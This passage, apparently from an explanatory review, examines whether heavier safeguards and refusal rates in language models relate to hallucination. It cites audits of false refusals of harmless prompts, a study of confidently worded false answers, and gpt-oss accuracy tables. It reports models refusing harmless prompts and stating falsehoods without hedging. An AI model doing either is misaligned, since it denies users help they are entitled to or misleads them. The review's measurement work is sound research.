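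Al Hasan and Biswas slightly overstate their result when they conclude that we can learn almost nothing from a model's refusal rate about how it handles harmful prompts. With 21 models, their result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and +0.41. The two models that judged the answers also disagreed substantially about harmful compliance, though they largely agreed about false refusals. Still, the figures are a good reason not to rank models on a single scale from lightly to heavily safeguarded.

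The audit did not count factual errors, and its models are older than the leaders on AA-Omniscience. One family, Llama, appears in both. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama models refuse harmless prompts relatively often, and do so consistently across generations. Jackson and colleagues place the much larger Llama 3.1 405B among the models with low hallucination rates. Taken alone, this would suggest that models that refuse more also hallucinate less.

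Claude Fable 5, by contrast, had unusually broad filters at launch in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. The filters probably did not cause the low rank, because they do not affect what the main model writes, and Artificial Analysis found that they rerouted relatively few tasks.

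Fable 5.1 is a similar case. Its cybersecurity filters fire more readily than those on Claude Opus 5, yet it attempted 93.4% of the AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. A model with strong filters against dangerous requests can evidently still have a strong tendency to answer ordinary ones.

Models that abstain more tend to give fewer false answers, but models with heavier safeguards do not consistently give more or fewer false answers than models with lighter ones. The second finding comes from a handful of models, too few to detect a small effect.

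### False answers that sound certain

A false answer does less damage if it is worded as uncertain. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how often this happens in five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the person or thing being asked about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

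Of the false answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges were a useful warning, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40% of unhedged answers.

The incomplete questions should have produced much more doubt. In about a third of cases, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. When they answered, only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

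When the name was missing, false answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of the answers given. But as a share of all questions, they fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models more often asked for clarification instead of answering.

The study may understate how much these models can hedge, because the system prompt asked for concise answers and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting. Hedging was also hard to grade. The two raters at first agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and grading again.

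Hedging generally does not lower a model's hallucination rate, because graders mark an answer by its content. A safety check could therefore help users by making a model express more doubt, or harm them by removing hedges, without changing that rate. Sadi and colleagues did not compare models with and without safety training, so their results do not show whether safety training has either effect.

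### Why these comparisons cannot settle the cause

Models from different developers differ in size, training text, reasoning and how much they were trained to abstain. Any of these can change how often a model hallucinates, and some tend to accompany heavy safeguards. Anthropic puts its broadest filters on its most capable models, which also recall the most facts. A developer that invests heavily in safety may also invest heavily in honesty. Safeguards and hallucination rates could therefore be correlated without one causing the other.

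OpenAI's two gpt-oss models show how much can change while safety training stays about the same. The larger has 117 billion weights and the smaller 21 billion. OpenAI gave both the same kinds of safety training, and on its standard test of forbidden requests both generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. Their factual answers differed far more. PersonQA, in this table, is a set of questions about people, and the last two columns are calculated from the others:

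| Test and model | Right | False | Neither | False, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% | 98% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 56% |

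OpenAI expected the gpt-oss models to do worse than o4-mini, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The two gpt-oss models fit this explanation, since the smaller one gave more false answers on both tests. But the larger model also took almost ten times as much computing to train, so size was not the only difference between them.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the denominator. On PersonQA, the smaller gpt-oss model gave more false answers than the larger one, but it ranks better in the last column because it also left more questions unanswered. On SimpleQA, using the last column's denominator moves gpt-oss-120b ahead of o4-mini. Someone could therefore choose whichever rate helped them blame safety training for hallucination or defend it.

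To isolate the effect of safety training or instructions, researchers would have to change nothing else and count the false statements. Several experiments come close. Sun, Zhang and colleagues varied safety training but did not count false answers separately. *Addition by Subtraction* tested popular myths, not names or dates. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora varied safety warnings, and Naik, Xu and colleagues varied safety instructions, but neither group counted errors in recalled facts.

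A developer that keeps several versions of a model could produce the missing count without much difficulty by giving the same factual questions to versions with no safety training, some and a lot, and counting each kind of response separately. The test would need many questions because chance alone can shift the difference between two versions. If about 20% of the answers are false, that shift would typically be about 1.8 percentage points on 1,000 questions, and 0.7 points on a set as large as AA-Omniscience.
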